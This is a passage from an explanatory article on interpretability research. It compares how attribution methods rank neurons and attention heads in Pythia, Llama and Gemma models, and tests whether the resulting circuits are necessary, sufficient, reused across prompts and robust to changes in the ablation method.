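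The ranking was much less stable further down. Switching between blocking and opening the paths through later MLPs changed few of the top 50 neurons but about two thirds of the top 1,024. Yao and colleagues tested both sets of 1,024 neurons, together with the relevant attention heads.

| | Paths through later MLPs blocked | Paths open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the 1,024 neurons and heads | 97.6% | 94.9% |
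| Sufficiency of the 1,024 neurons and heads | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| Share of the neurons' added necessity due to the top 16 | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| Share of the neurons' added sufficiency due to the top 16 | 64.6% | 66.3% |

The two sets performed almost equally well despite their small overlap. Most of the effect comes from the few neurons at the top, which both rankings include, so we can't use this kind of group test to determine which ranking of the lower neurons is right.

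A ranking may also go out of date during training. Yao and colleagues counted how many top neurons at the subject position they needed to reach 50% on both tests without any other components. The number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at step 143,000, the end of training. The final set still included 18 of the 21 neurons they needed at step 18,000. But almost none of the earlier neurons remained in two training runs of a smaller model, pythia-410m, that had sudden setbacks (0 of 12 in one run and 1 of 35 in the other).

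### New sentences and new words

Yao and colleagues then tried the same 18 neurons and head on other kinds of sentence.

| Test | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original structure | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
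| No second noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
| New subjects | The lawyer near the doctors | – | 82% |
| New verbs | The guard near the doctors (run/runs) | – | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | – | 42% |

The circuit clearly doesn't depend on the specific words used to produce the ranking. The Wikipedia sentences are a less demanding test than they seem, because most of the 80 have nearly the same structure as the original sentences ("The", a noun, a prepositional phrase and then the verb).

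The circuit works much less well when an adverb such as "often" comes before the verb. The model still prefers the correct verb form in these sentences, with a gap of 3.70, but swapping the circuit's activations only lowers the gap to 0.56, which doesn't reverse the preference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last token may work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, the model uses other neurons after "often", and a ranking computed on the original sentences would not reveal them.

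These tests apply one fixed circuit to new sentences. They show that its neurons still matter there, but not that the neurons would rank in the same order if we scored them again.

### Questions about state capitals

Arora and colleagues relied more on manual selection in their study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", 257 neurons had high scores. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

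They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a single factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Five of the six groups changed the model's first choice in a way that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Rescaling the sixth group, "state", did not change the first choice.

This shows that some high-scoring neurons can control the answer, but not how many of the 257 can. The researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions and set the factors by hand, and a factor of −4 may push an activation far outside its normal range. The first section's test of neuron 8079 in layer 23, the highest-scoring member of the "say a capital" group, is more convincing. Arora and colleagues applied the same factors to all 50 questions and could switch most answers from the capital to the state.

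Their target may explain why the "state" group had no visible effect. The target is the sum of the five highest logits, so a group that raises all five equally gets a high score, but removing it doesn't change their order.

### Do the same neurons recur across prompts?

In both case studies, the prompts are very similar to one another. Li and Subramani used the six more varied tasks on which they compared zero and mean ablation. For each task, they measured how much of a prompt's selection, the 10% of units with the highest scores, recurred on other prompts:

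reuse = average share of a prompt's selected units that at least half of all prompts also select

They did this for heads and whole MLP blocks, and separately for neurons. They also asked whether the recurring units were specific to their task, by setting them all to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy:

specificity gap = loss from ablating the task's own units − average loss from ablating the other tasks' units

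If ablating the units for addition lowers the addition score by 60 percentage points, and ablating the units for the other five tasks lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 30 points.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
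| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The heads and blocks recur on most prompts, but many also recur on other tasks. With integrated gradients, two tasks shared on average 56% of the components that either used, and with RelP the overlap was smaller but still substantial. In Llama-3.2-3B, integrated gradients selected 17 components for every one of the six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. This is unsurprising because a block contains thousands of neurons, which may serve different tasks. Neurons are far more task-specific, but most of those selected on one prompt are selected on fewer than half of the other prompts.

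A neuron that reaches the top 10% on 49% of a task's prompts counts as not recurring, so a reuse figure of 4% does not mean that two prompts share only 4% of their top neurons. Every model in the study has at least 229,376 neurons, so the top 10% contains about 23,000 or more, compared with 18 in Yao and colleagues' circuit. Many of the neurons in the top 10% probably have scores so small that their order is mostly noise. If we ranked neurons at random, practically none would reach the top 10% on half of a task's 1,000 prompts, so even 4% is far more than chance.

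Neurons were still reused much less than heads and blocks when Li and Subramani selected only the top 1%. They also tried features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B, in case neurons were the wrong unit. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. Reuse of heads and blocks was at least 91% on every task.

In Li and Subramani's study, integrated gradients and RelP selected quite different neurons for the same task. The sets of neurons that recurred under each method had an overlap of only 0.16, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. Yao and colleagues' 44 shared neurons out of 50 give 0.79 by the same measure. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Yao and colleagues compared the top 50 neurons after averaging over similar sentences, whereas Li and Subramani compared much larger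 sets selected prompt by prompt. Li and Subramani also used IG-inputs, which interpolates the token embeddings, and computed the RelP coefficients on the counterfactual prompt. The agreement that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia is therefore weak evidence that the two methods would agree on other tasks or lower in the ranking.

Some neurons recur across tasks that need the same computation. Shilov and colleagues ranked the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B by their average absolute score on four kinds of question. They compared the top 40 with neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified by another method in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026).

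| Questions about | Known neurons found in the top 40 |
|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 |
| Hours | 20 of 26 |
| Months | 13 of 16 |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 |

A random top 40 would usually contain none of them. The test ignores signs, and we don't know whether the other neurons in each top 40 are errors or neurons that the earlier method missed.

### Neurons that score highly on almost anything

Some neurons rank near the top on a large share of prompts, whatever the text is about. Shilov and colleagues call a neuron "always on" if it is among the five highest-scoring neurons in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. They found 17 in the first 30 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The name is slightly misleading because the definition depends on how often a neuron scores highly, not how often it fires.

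Such neurons can mislead a researcher who ranks neurons on only one task. Their scores may be correct, and ablating them may well damage the answer, but ablating them could damage almost any other answer too. Ranking neurons again on unrelated text reveals them. Using a mean baseline also removes from the ranking those whose activation hardly varies between prompts.

Shilov and colleagues excluded always-on neurons when searching for groups, but left them active when testing whether a group was sufficient. One group consists of six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", they ablated all 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four always-on neurons that aren't specific to "an". The predictions changed little, with a median KL divergence of 0.053.

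This group also held up on new text. Shilov and colleagues tested it on ten million prompts they had not used to find the groups. The full group passed their tests on 20,339 of these prompts, and 99.7% of those ended in "an". But most predictions have no such explanation so far. Some group of up to 128 neurons passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, and for 12 or more layers at once on 3.3%.

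### What averages hide

Yao and colleagues average signed scores over their sentences before ranking, so scores of +1 and −1 cancel, and a neuron that affects both answers can drop out of the ranking. An average can also hide the fact that a neuron matters on only a few prompts. Here are made-up scores for three neurons on four prompts:

| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average score | Average size |
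|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The average score hides B and makes A and C look the same, while the average size makes all three look the same. To tell them apart, we also need to know how often each one's score is positive and how often it is negative.

Whether B belongs in the ranking depends on the question. In the agreement task, a neuron that always favours "is" helps with singular subjects and hurts with plural ones. It contributes nothing to agreement, so an average of zero is right. By contrast, the copy-suppressing head from the previous section suppresses copying on every prompt where a word is repeated, which helps when the repeated word is wrong and hurts when it is right. Its average over a mixture of such prompts could therefore be close to zero even though it consistently affects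 the output.

The subject neurons in the Pythia circuit are more like C, because they respond mainly to plural nouns. For example, neuron 3793 in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and −0.10 on singular ones, so with a zero baseline it will usually score close to zero on a singular sentence. A ranking from singular sentences alone could miss it, even though setting it to its plural value would push the model towards the plural verb. A counterfactual baseline avoids this because the change in activation is large in both directions.

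This may also help explain why the two baselines produced the same top 50. Such a neuron gets a high score on only half of the sentences with a zero baseline but on all of them with a counterfactual baseline, so its average roughly doubles. If the same happens to most of the top neurons, their order won't change.

### High scores without control

A neuron can contribute to an answer without controlling it. The clearest example in Li and Subramani's results is the John-and-Mary task, where ablating the neurons that recurred across prompts did not change accuracy.

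Li and Subramani's experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. On this task, 256 features had high scores on at least half of the prompts, yet the model still got every answer right without them. But when they ablated the top 10% of features for each prompt separately, the log probability of the correct name fell by between 12 and 20. They conclude that the recurring features represent the fixed wording of the prompts, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Keeping only the recurring features can therefore discard the ones that select the name.

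A neuron may also seem to lack control because others can replace it. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six "an" neurons on 100 prompts. In each test, they ablated the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only neuron 11888 in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except neuron 11888 and neuron 3846 in layer 5 | 0.65 |
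| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 restores most of the prediction on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. If we only removed the six neurons one at a time, we would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much depends on the details of the test?

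Many circuit studies report faithfulness, the share of the target that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Li and Subramani cite *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) as evidence that standard faithfulness scores can be fragile. Yao and colleagues avoid faithfulness because "everything outside the circuit" is hard to define, especially for a single component.

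This choice affects their own results. They report that their circuit is 78% necessary, compared with an agreement gap of zero. If we instead compare it with the effect of ablating the head and all the neurons in the same layers and positions, the circuit accounts for 94% of the possible effect, using the same measurements.

How complete a circuit looks can also depend on which layers are included in the comparison. Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP block because ablating it at the subject position raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy) from 4.05 to 4.86, while ablating the block in layer 5 changed it by only 0.01. They suggest that the first block may construct the information about number that the circuit then transports. If they had included it, their circuit would probably have looked less complete.

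The value that replaces an ablated activation usually changes the size of a result more than its direction. When Li and Subramani switched from zero to mean ablation, the specificity gap for neurons rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points with integrated gradients, and from 26.8 to 30.7 points with RelP. In Llama-3.2-3B, the RelP gap rose from 17.5 to 26.4 points. Neurons were much more specific than heads and blocks under either method. Arora and colleagues found better agreement circuits with RelP than with integrated gradients under both kinds of ablation.

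Ablating more neurons can do less damage. On the prompts ending in "an", ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating every neuron in their layers except the four always-on ones gave 3.15. This may be because the remaining neurons push the model towards other words when only the six are ablated. If we scored the six by their share of the damage from the larger ablation, they would get 158%.
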